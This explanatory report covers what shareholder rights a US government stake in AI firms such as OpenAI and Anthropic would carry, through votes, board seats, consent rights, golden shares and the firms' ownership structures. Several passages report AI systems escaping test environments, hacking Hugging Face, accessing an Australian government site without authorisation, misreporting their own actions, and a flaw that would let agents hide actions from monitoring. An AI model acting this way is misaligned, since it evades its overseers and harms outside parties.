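# Governance rights for governments that own shares in AI companies

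## Why are governments considering shares in AI companies, and what does a share give its holder?

Governments can own shares in companies, as pension funds and private individuals can, and many own shares in oil companies, railways, banks and airlines. Since 2025 the United States has taken stakes in chipmakers, mining firms and other businesses it considers strategic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41 of these businesses in an analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A public shareholder is a government that owns shares, or a fund or agency that owns them on its behalf.

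In 2026, discussion in Washington turned to the companies that build the most capable AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In February, xAI had already received $3 billion from Humain, an AI company that the Saudi state controls through its sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund that holds shares and other assets for the public), according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

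One reason people want the American government to own shares in AI companies is inequality. If AI raises the income of those who own machines and lowers the income of those who work, the gain goes to the owners of AI companies, and few Americans own much. The top 1% hold nearly a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold 2.5%, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to have both money from the companies and a say in what they do.

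The companies have their own reasons for wanting a government shareholder. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public should share in the gains, and the other motives suggested here are guesses. A stake could earn goodwill from an administration that had recently held up model releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI, which is losing money ahead of a stock market listing, wants a government shareholder as a signal to investors that Washington will help it find customers. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), an investor in both companies called the idea of a government stake a "political move".

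A person who wants cheques for citizens and a person who wants influence over AI safety need different things from a share.

### What a share consists of

A company is a legal person that owns its offices, chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Its shareholders do not own these assets directly, but they hold rights against the company. Some are economic rights, meaning claims on money, such as dividends and the proceeds of a sale. The others are governance rights, meaning powers over decisions: votes, board seats, vetoes and access to information.

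Shareholders decide very little about the business directly. They elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and other managers decide the rest. Managers normally decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, though sometimes the board does. Shareholders almost never vote on it.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care, no matter who put them on the board. A director nominated by a government therefore cannot simply take orders from a ministry, or run the company for the government's benefit at the other shareholders' expense. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives the directors some legal room to delay a profitable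 product for the sake of safety, but it does not give the public a vote.

The size of a government's stake describes its claim to a company's money, while the terms of its shares determine how much say it has. For example, a government that owns 50 of a company's 1,000 shares, or 5%, receives $200 if the company pays a dividend of $4 a share. If two candidates compete for a board seat, the government's 50 votes change nothing when the other shareholders split 600 to 350, but they decide the election when the split is 480 to 470. If the company had issued those 50 shares without votes, the government would still receive $200 but would have no influence in either case. A company can also issue a single special share that pays almost nothing but lets its holder block a sale of the business.

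The financial return is uncertain too. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, that he expects no dividends "in any normal sense" from AI companies for a very long time. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, including the shares it pays to staff, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. A government that wanted cash soon would have to sell shares, and the buyer would get any votes attached to them.

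### How the idea reached the AI developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, well before it became public. In a story carried by the Miami Herald, one person with knowledge of the pitch said it included AI companies donating some of their equity to start a fund. OpenAI declined to comment on that.

The public version came on 6 April 2026, when OpenAI released a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. On the paper's web page, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One of them is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to seed the fund. It could invest in AI companies and in the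 wider set of firms that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI did not specify where the money would come from. In the passage, OpenAI also does not mention votes or board seats, or offer its own shares. Such a fund could buy shares in many companies and own very little of OpenAI.

In May the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, went a little further and wrote about giving people "a stake and a voice" in how economic change unfolds. The passage that the press quoted did not connect this voice to shareholder votes.

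The subject then became political within a week. On 2 June Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund, which would get votes and board seats. On the morning of 5 June David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked nationalisation of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The same day, when reporters asked President Trump about the government's own plans, he said he was talking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies about acquiring "pieces" of them, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'*, and he described the result as a partnership with the public. He gave no figure. Supporters of the idea in the industry were thinking of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

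It is unclear how many companies were in those conversations. *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites four unnamed people who said the president's remarks had surprised some of the leading firms. Trump promised to gather "the top 12 or 15 executives" soon, but on 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the meeting had not taken place by 17 June, when the article was published. The article also reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had been cold to the idea, and that an AI lobbyist doubted even the companies that spoke favorably of it would do anything to advance it.

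### The 5% proposal

On 2 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in early conversations with the Trump administration, citing two people familiar with the talks. The Irish Times also published the report, as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's executives wanted each leading American AI developer to hand over the same share, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and pays dividends to its government and residents.

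The same sources called the talks "conceptual" and said a deal might require an act of Congress. Some retellings were firmer than the original, such as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, which used "would still require" instead of "might require". Axios thought a deal would likely need Congress because the administration acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, an existing law that funds semiconductor production, and has no such law for AI developers.

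Trump has expressed interest on the record. OpenAI has also openly supported a public fund, and Sanders has confirmed that he discussed the idea with Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The 5% figure, the plan to include OpenAI's rivals and the account of who spoke to whom inside the administration all come from unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, and the White House did not immediately respond.

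Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks, though the evidence is thin. *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration. The article's summary, however, attributes the denial to Anthropic itself. This doesn't mean Anthropic opposes public ownership, since it mentioned both sovereign wealth funds and capital accounts for citizens in a policy framework in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a tax on AI firms to pay for a universal basic income.

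### Where the shares would go

People familiar with the discussions told Mueller that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The two had not reached a decision.

Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, are tax-deferred investment accounts for American children that hold index funds (funds that own a little of every company on a list). Bessent has argued for them publicly by saying that 38% of American households own nothing in the stock market (interview reported in Fortune, 2026). Lutnick's approach would require someone to design a new sovereign wealth fund, because the administration abandoned its plan for a general one in 2025 amid concern over the national debt. Altman's first version apparently combined the two approaches, as part Alaska fund and part children's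 accounts.

The choice between a sovereign wealth fund and children's accounts affects control as well as who gets the money. A sovereign wealth fund would be a single owner that could vote all the shares and ask the company questions. If the shares were spread across millions of children's accounts, there would be no such owner. In an ordinary index fund, the fund manager votes, and the people whose savings are in the fund have no direct say. A 5% stake might matter in a close election of directors if it were held as one block, but not if it were split into tiny holdings with nobody to coordinate them.

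### Where things stood in December 2026

Trump returned to the subject in an interview that TIME (2026) published on 1 October. Asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", as *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported. He flatly rejected nationalising the leading AI laboratories in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's Italian account, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He therefore seems to accept the government owning some shares in the companies but not taking them over.

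By early December neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal or any agreed terms. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and some of them want to investigate the stakes that the administration already holds. If a deal needs an act of Congress, it now needs their votes. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal trouble, including accusations of insider trading. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, so a government with the money and legal authority can buy its shares on the open market. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

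The value of the proposed 5% stake has also changed. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which made the stake worth $42.6 billion, as Ziady (2026) calculated for CNN in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. In November Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the valuation in a new funding round at $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $62.5 billion. If the government sold the whole stake at that price and divided the money among roughly 340 million Americans, each would receive a single payment of about $184.

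It probably could not. A private valuation takes the price that a few investors agreed to pay for some of the shares and applies it to all of them. According to Exame, OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, cut both numbers after finding too little demand, and had still not completed the smaller round on 1 December. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, every existing holder's portion would shrink by a twentieth, so an investor with 10% would end up with 9.5%. OpenAI's other shareholders would then be the ones making the gift to the public, and they would have reason to care about its terms.

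Reports of the talks cover the size of the stake and where the shares might go, but not the governance rights attached to them. Chivers (2026) noted in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that Altman has floated public equity without the board positions that Sanders wants, and the government's Intel shares came without a board seat. Both suggest a passive stake, a shareholding whose owner has given up, or promised not to use, most governance rights. Sanders is asking for a governing stake, whose owner is meant to use votes and board seats to shape the company's decisions. But a 5% holding could still carry ordinary votes, which might be cast by a cabinet secretary, the trustees of a fund, or an official who answers to the president. The talks left open whether anyone would vote the shares, and on whose instructions.

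## Which shareholder rights would reach decisions about AI safety and strategy?

In September 2026 OpenAI made two decisions of the kind a government worried about AI safety would want to influence. It paused the training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a flaw in the network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the internet. It also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Astra was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes acted without the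 user's permission.

If the American government had owned 5% of OpenAI in September 2026, in ordinary shares with no special terms, it would have had no part in the decisions to pause and resume frontier model training. It might have learned of the pause from the news. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around 20 September. It became public on the weekend of 26 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

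### Who makes safety decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their shareholders' default rights. OpenAI's safety rules follow the usual division of work between managers and the board. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject them (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The committee also oversees major model releases (*Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments*, 2025). OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

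OpenAI can change its safety rules without asking shareholders. It wrote one set of these rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Senior staff and executives may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and a shareholder without special rights would learn of them at the same time as the public.

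Some safety decisions must be made before a board could meet or shareholders could vote. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

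Of the six decisions below, only a merger normally goes to the shareholders.

| Decision | Who normally decides | Do shareholders vote? | Right that could give a public shareholder a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a large training run | Managers | No | Consent right |
| Releasing a model | Managers, sometimes with board oversight | No | Consent right, or a board seat if the board reviews releases |
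| Weakening a safety framework | Managers, sometimes with board oversight | No | Consent right or golden share that names the document |
| Security spending | Managers, within a budget that the board approves | No | Board seat, or a contract that sets a minimum |
| Merger | The board, then shareholders | Usually | Ordinary votes, consent right or golden share |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | No | Enough board seats |

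### Ordinary votes

An ordinary share carries one vote unless the company provides otherwise in its charter, the founding document that sets out the classes of shares and their powers. Delaware's corporation statute gives shareholders a vote on directors, most changes to the charter, mergers, and the sale of substantially all the company's assets. A merger normally needs approval from the board and then from a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. A shareholder with 5% can change the result of a close vote but cannot bring a merger to a vote.

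A company can also arrange a deal to avoid a shareholder vote. Its shareholders often have no vote when it buys another business through a subsidiary. It can acquire a rival's technology and researchers without a merger by licensing the technology and hiring the researchers.

Shareholders of listed American companies can also propose resolutions, for example one asking Anthropic to let outsiders review each model before release. Most such resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore one that passes, though it can embarrass the board into acting. Shareholders usually have to wait for the annual meeting to vote on a proposal, which could be too late to influence a decision like OpenAI's September pause, which lasted less than two weeks.

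Some shares have few votes or none. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), an analysis for institutional investors, notes that a 5% stake in Alphabet, Google's parent, would make a government one of the company's largest institutional holders, close behind the fund managers Vanguard, with roughly 7%, and BlackRock, with 6%. But Alphabet and Meta each have a class of shares with extra votes, so a holding of that size would bring much less control than its value suggests. The analysis adds that a government without votes could still influence the company through its regulators. That may well be true, but a government has that influence whether or not it owns shares.

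A 5% holder would also have the right to sue. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can go to court if they think the directors have failed to balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. These lawsuits are hard to win, because the law protects a director who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A lawsuit over the 1 October restart would probably have failed for that reason, and it would have come after the restart.

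### Electing and removing directors

Under straight voting, the usual American method of electing directors, each share carries one vote for each open seat, and a holder cannot give one candidate more than one vote per share. Whoever casts a majority of the votes can fill every seat. A government with 50% of the shares can therefore elect the whole board alone if some other shareholders do not vote. For example, if holders of 80% of the remaining shares vote, the government casts 50 of every 90 votes, or 55.6%. A government with 5% cannot elect anyone unless other shareholders support its candidate.

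Cumulative voting helps minority shareholders elect directors. Each share carries as many votes as there are board seats, and its holder may put them all on one candidate. Suppose a company has ten seats and 1,000 shares, all of which are voted. A holder of 91 shares can give all 910 of its votes to one candidate. The owners of the other 909 shares have 9,090 votes. To fill all ten seats, they would have to split these votes among ten candidates. An even split gives each candidate 909 votes, one fewer than the minority's candidate has, so the holder of 91 shares can be sure of electing one director.

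Under cumulative voting, a holder needs more than *n*/(*D* + 1) of the votes cast to guarantee *n* of *D* seats. For one seat of ten, that is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. A 5% holder falls short even if a fifth of the other shares do not vote, because its share of the votes cast rises only to 6.2%. It would need a board of at least 20 seats, all up for election at once, or a very low turnout. The 50% holder in the earlier example, with 55.6% of the votes cast, would be guaranteed six seats of ten instead of all ten.

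Delaware companies use cumulative voting only if their charter provides for it. A company can also weaken its effect by electing the board in stages. If only three of the ten seats come up each year, a shareholder needs more than a quarter of the votes to be sure of winning one. Some charters give ordinary shareholders no say in choosing directors. OpenAI's, for example, lets its non-profit foundation appoint them.

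A 5% holder that wants a director would have to negotiate for one, as investors in start-ups do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms commonly insist on board seats to reduce their risk. The company can attach the seat to a special class of shares in its charter or promise it in a contract with the shareholder. The contract should also specify who can remove the director, because a majority of shareholders can usually remove directors without giving a reason and might otherwise remove the government's nominee.

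A nominee on a board of ten can ask questions and demand that the minutes record an objection, but the other nine directors can outvote the nominee. They can also weaken the seat by enlarging the board or by giving the important work to a committee without the nominee. At OpenAI, the nominee might miss the safety work even if nobody intended it, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, and a seat on the company's board does not include a place on that committee. In September, a nominee might have had notice of the pause and a chance to speak if the board discussed it. The nominee would have had a vote only if the managers had asked the board to decide, and would not have had a veto.

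Board seats matter most for the choice of chief executive, but a board's decision may not hold if employees oppose it, as happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back as chief executive on 22 November, with a new board. The old directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not keep the company together afterwards. A government with a majority of the seats could meet the same resistance, especially if rivals were eager to hire the staff.

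Fan and Nguyen conclude that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a law would put safety on the board's agenda even if the government owned no shares, though the committee's directors would still answer to whoever appointed them.

### What a director may tell the government

The duty of loyalty limits what a government's director can tell the government. He must keep the board's information confidential and may use it only in the company's interest. If he learned on 20 September that a model had found a way onto the internet, he could not simply tell the Commerce Department. A description of the network flaw could help an attacker before engineers repaired it, and news of a pause could help competitors.

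The duty has exceptions. Delaware courts have accepted that a director appointed by an investor may, in some circumstances, share board information with that investor. This works fairly well for a venture capital firm, where a few partners read the papers and share an interest in the company's success. "The investor" is much harder to identify when the shareholder is the United States. The Treasury might hold the shares while another department buys the company's models and a third investigates it. If the government also owned shares in Google and Anthropic, OpenAI would worry about its plans reaching the people who oversee those stakes.

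Public records law adds to the difficulty, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The Act exempts confidential business information, but OpenAI would have to rely on officials to apply the exemption and on courts to uphold it. Insider trading, which Trump raised about Nvidia, is another problem. A fund that knew about a pause before the market did could not lawfully trade the company's shares on that knowledge.

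A written agreement can deal with some of this. It might name a small group of officials who may see safety information, forbid them to pass it to procurement or enforcement staff, and stop the fund from trading while they hold it. The director could then speak to that group without breaking his duty. He would still have to keep confidential everything the agreement did not cover, and the board could meet without him when it discussed a dispute with the government.

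The government may learn more as a regulator than as a shareholder. Frontier AI laws require OpenAI to report some serious safety incidents to the authorities, and a director's duty of confidentiality does not excuse the company from reporting them. The government also does not need to own shares to issue a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify).

### Observers and information rights

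Instead of a director, a shareholder can ask for a board observer, who attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. Observers do not normally owe the company a director's fiduciary duty, so they can speak more openly for the government, but the contract that creates the seat almost always binds them to confidentiality. It usually also lets the board exclude them when it takes legal advice or discusses a conflict with the shareholder. An observer at OpenAI in September could have had notice and a chance to speak if the board met about the pause, but might not have if managers handled it without a meeting.

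Delaware law also gives every shareholder the right to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. A 2025 amendment focused this right on formal documents, including board minutes, papers sent to the board, and annual financial statements. The shareholder must explain what it wants and why. If the company refuses or fails to reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask a court to order the inspection.

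This right lets shareholders examine decisions only after they are made. Some weeks after the training pause, a shareholder might have used it to get the minutes of a board discussion, but probably not the logs of what the model did. A company can also limit what its records show by settling matters before they reach the board. The statute has another gap at OpenAI, because a shareholder in the company is not a shareholder in the non-profit foundation whose committee oversees safety.

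A contract can provide for much more. It could require the company to tell the government within a day when it pauses a training run for safety reasons, and again before it resumes. It could also require the company to report test results, serious incidents and its reasons for a release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, before AI companies use a highly advanced system internally, they share this sort of information with relevant government agencies, including what the system can do and which safety measures apply. The paper does not tie this recommendation to share ownership.

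The contract has to say who receives notice of an incident and by when. One of OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website in June 2026. Australia heard about it in September, through an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times. That email would arguably have satisfied a bare promise to "inform the government". How the contract defines a reportable incident also matters, because a company that must report every "serious incident" has some freedom to decide what is serious.

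Outsiders can get deep access without owning shares. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported in October. A 5% shareholder using its inspection right would have struggled to discover any of these weaknesses. To use the same access, a government would need a contract that allowed technical testing and people who knew how to do it.

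### Consent rights

A consent right would let a small shareholder block a decision, which none of the rights covered so far would do. The company agrees not to make certain listed decisions without the holder's approval. It can put the right in a contract or in its charter, where it is usually attached to preferred shares (a class with privileges that ordinary shares lack). Since 2024, Delaware's statute has expressly allowed companies to grant shareholders such rights by contract. Venture investors often have consent rights over a sale of the company or a new issue of shares, whatever percentage they own.

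A consent right could also cover safety decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. A consent right could require the company to send that documentation to the public shareholder and wait, say, ten days for an answer.

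A consent right over model releases would have changed nothing in September, because OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A consent right over the training pause would have been harmful if it had made staff wait for approval before stopping. A veto might have mattered for the decision to restart training. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses the agents found, and judged for itself that training could resume. A government with a consent right over restarts could have refused until outsiders had checked the repairs. It could not have used that right to order the pause, because a veto can only block changes.

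The holder might also use its veto for other purposes. A fund that needed dividends could approve every restart quickly. An administration could withhold approval until the company conceded an unrelated dispute, and an ordinary consent clause would not prevent it from trying.

The company could work around the wording of each clause. If the clause covers training runs above a certain amount of computation, engineers can split the work into smaller runs or keep improving an old model. If it covers public releases, the company can use the model internally, where Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first and where some may remain permanently. If it covers changes to a named safety framework, managers can leave the text alone and interpret it more loosely. OpenAI's two safety frameworks overlap and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a veto over changes to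 only one would leave much uncovered. OpenAI was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a government holding a veto would have had to judge whether each change weakened it.

A contract that requires the company to keep monitoring all runs of a certain kind would protect security spending more directly than a veto over the annual budget. OpenAI's August monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used in the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also wrote in August that its higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A manager under pressure to cut costs might try to cut this spending. A budget veto lets the shareholder reject the cut, but then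 the company has no approved budget and both sides have to bargain. A monitoring requirement would also be harder to dodge than a minimum spending requirement, which the company could meet by relabelling other costs as security.

If the company ignores a contractual consent right, the holder can sue for damages or ask a court to stop the decision. If the right is in the charter, the court may treat the decision as invalid. Either remedy works better for a merger, which takes months to complete, than for a model release. Once the company publishes a model's weights, a court cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

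### Golden shares

A golden share is a consent right in the form of a share. The charter creates a class with a single share, gives that share almost no financial rights, and lists the decisions that need its holder's approval. These decisions usually concern who owns the company and where it operates, as with the golden share that the United States took in U.S. Steel in 2025. An AI company's charter could also require the holder's approval to release a model or change a safety framework.

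The veto attached to a golden share does not depend on how many shares the government owns, so issuing new shares does not dilute it. A government could give all of its ordinary shares to children's accounts and still keep the veto by retaining the golden share.

A golden share with the usual list of veto rights would not have helped a government in September 2026, because neither the pause nor the cancelled release involved a change of ownership. If the list had included restarts, the share would have given the government the same veto as a contract, but no right to notice unless the charter added one. Without notice, the government might not have learned of a restart in time to object.

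Companies can sometimes get around the veto attached to a government's share. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its special rights, so the other shareholders cannot delete the veto on their own. But a merger can cancel the share along with the old company, unless the charter expressly protects it against mergers. Managers could also move the AI research into a subsidiary or joint venture that the list does not mention. A careful draft would name the activity and cover every company in the group that carries it out.

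### Protection against dilution

AI developers often raise money by issuing shares, which reduces the percentage owned by every existing shareholder who does not buy more. Suppose again that the government owns 50 of a company's 1,000 shares, or 5%. If the company issues another 250 shares, a 25% increase, and the government buys none, its stake falls to 4%. A second 25% increase would reduce it to 3.2%. The government's shares may be worth more than before, but they carry a smaller fraction of the votes.

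The company can reduce the government's share of the votes by more than its ownership stake by issuing shares with extra votes. If it gives its founders 100 new shares with ten votes each, the government in the example still owns 4.5% of the shares but casts only 2.5% of the votes. Delaware law lets the board do this if the charter has already authorised such shares.

A pre-emptive right protects existing shareholders from dilution by letting them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. In Delaware, shareholders have this right only if the charter or a contract grants it. To keep a 5% stake, the government would have to buy 5% of the new shares. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion and issued new shares equal to a quarter of those outstanding, that would cost about $15.6 billion. Congress would presumably have to provide the money, perhaps within the few weeks it takes a funding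 round to close.

The company could instead promise free shares to keep the government's stake at 5%. The other shareholders would bear the government's part of the dilution at every funding round, and new investors would pay less for their shares or ask for the promise to end. Many start-up investors have a narrower protection that gives them extra shares only if the company sells stock at a lower price than they paid. That protection would not have helped a holder of OpenAI shares while the valuation was rising.

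Dilution can end other rights. Contracts often cancel a board seat or a veto when the holder's stake falls below a set level. If that level were 4.5%, the government would lose its board seat after the share issue in the example, without a vote to remove its director. A government could ask for rights that last as long as it keeps its original shares, even if new share issues reduce its percentage stake.

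A government that holds a safety veto through preferred shares may lose it in a financial crisis. Fan and Nguyen explain that when a start-up runs short of money and has to sell shares at a lower price, the new investors may insist that existing investors convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones, and may install their own board. The government could refuse to convert its shares if its contract allowed, but it would then have to choose between keeping its veto and rescuing a company in which the public owned shares.

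## How do the AI companies' own ownership structures limit a new public shareholder?

To get a board seat or a veto at a leading American AI developer, a government would have to bargain with whoever already controls the company. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. A trust and the founders share control of Anthropic, and founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

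| Company | Who chooses the directors | What 5% in ordinary shares would add | Extra term that could reach a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No vote on appointing directors | Seat on the Foundation's safety committee, or a consent right |
| Anthropic | A trust (four of seven seats) and the founders (in effect, the other three) | About 2.5% of the vote for three seats | Consent right, or a director whom the trust agrees to elect |
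| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Less than 5% of the vote | Consent right |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Less than 5% of the vote, or none | Consent right |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Less than 5% of the vote | Consent right that names the AI business |

### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The corporation builds the models and issues shares to investors. The Foundation can remove the corporation's directors, and its special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

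A government with 5% of OpenAI in ordinary shares could not vote for directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that can, except in some acquisitions. It also needs approval for charter changes that would particularly harm the Class N shares. If a change would materially reduce the Foundation's rights, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The federal government might therefore have to wait for a state official to review any deal that gave it a special share.

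A seat on the company's board would not give a government a seat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these issues the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits. A director nominated by a government would have to follow the same rule, so a Treasury that wanted dividends could not properly use its nominee to argue for an early release.

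The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a model's delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance. The testimony weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

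The committee's members are part-time directors, who may also be too far from the work to catch problems early. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee knew about any of this, or that it had its own staff to help it find out.

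A government that wanted a say in such decisions could ask the Foundation to appoint the government's nominee to its board and then to the committee. The nominee would owe duties to the Foundation's mission and the public it serves, which fits a public purpose better than a duty to shareholders. The government would not need to own shares, since the Foundation has no shareholders. But a committee member cannot stop an evaluation they learn of only after it has gone wrong, so the government would also want a contract requiring staff to report incidents to the committee and get its approval before resuming the evaluation.

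OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is hard to tell whether the right covers restarting a training run. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's and the committee's rights will remain in force after a stock market listing.

### What the attorneys general can enforce without shares

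The attorneys general of California and Delaware already hold governance rights at OpenAI, though neither state got them by buying shares. They are responsible for protecting charities' assets, so they could have challenged OpenAI's plan to move its business into a new company. They obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission.

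California's agreement gives Attorney General Rob Bonta meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. He gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change to its rights, a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

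Bonta can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's written consent. Abolishing the safety committee or giving its powers to the company's managers would be a fairly clear breach. It would be harder to prove that directors had considered profit when they made a safety decision. Bonta cannot veto the plans he is told about, although 21 days' notice would give him time to ask a court to stop one. The agreement also does not let him order the committee to halt a model.

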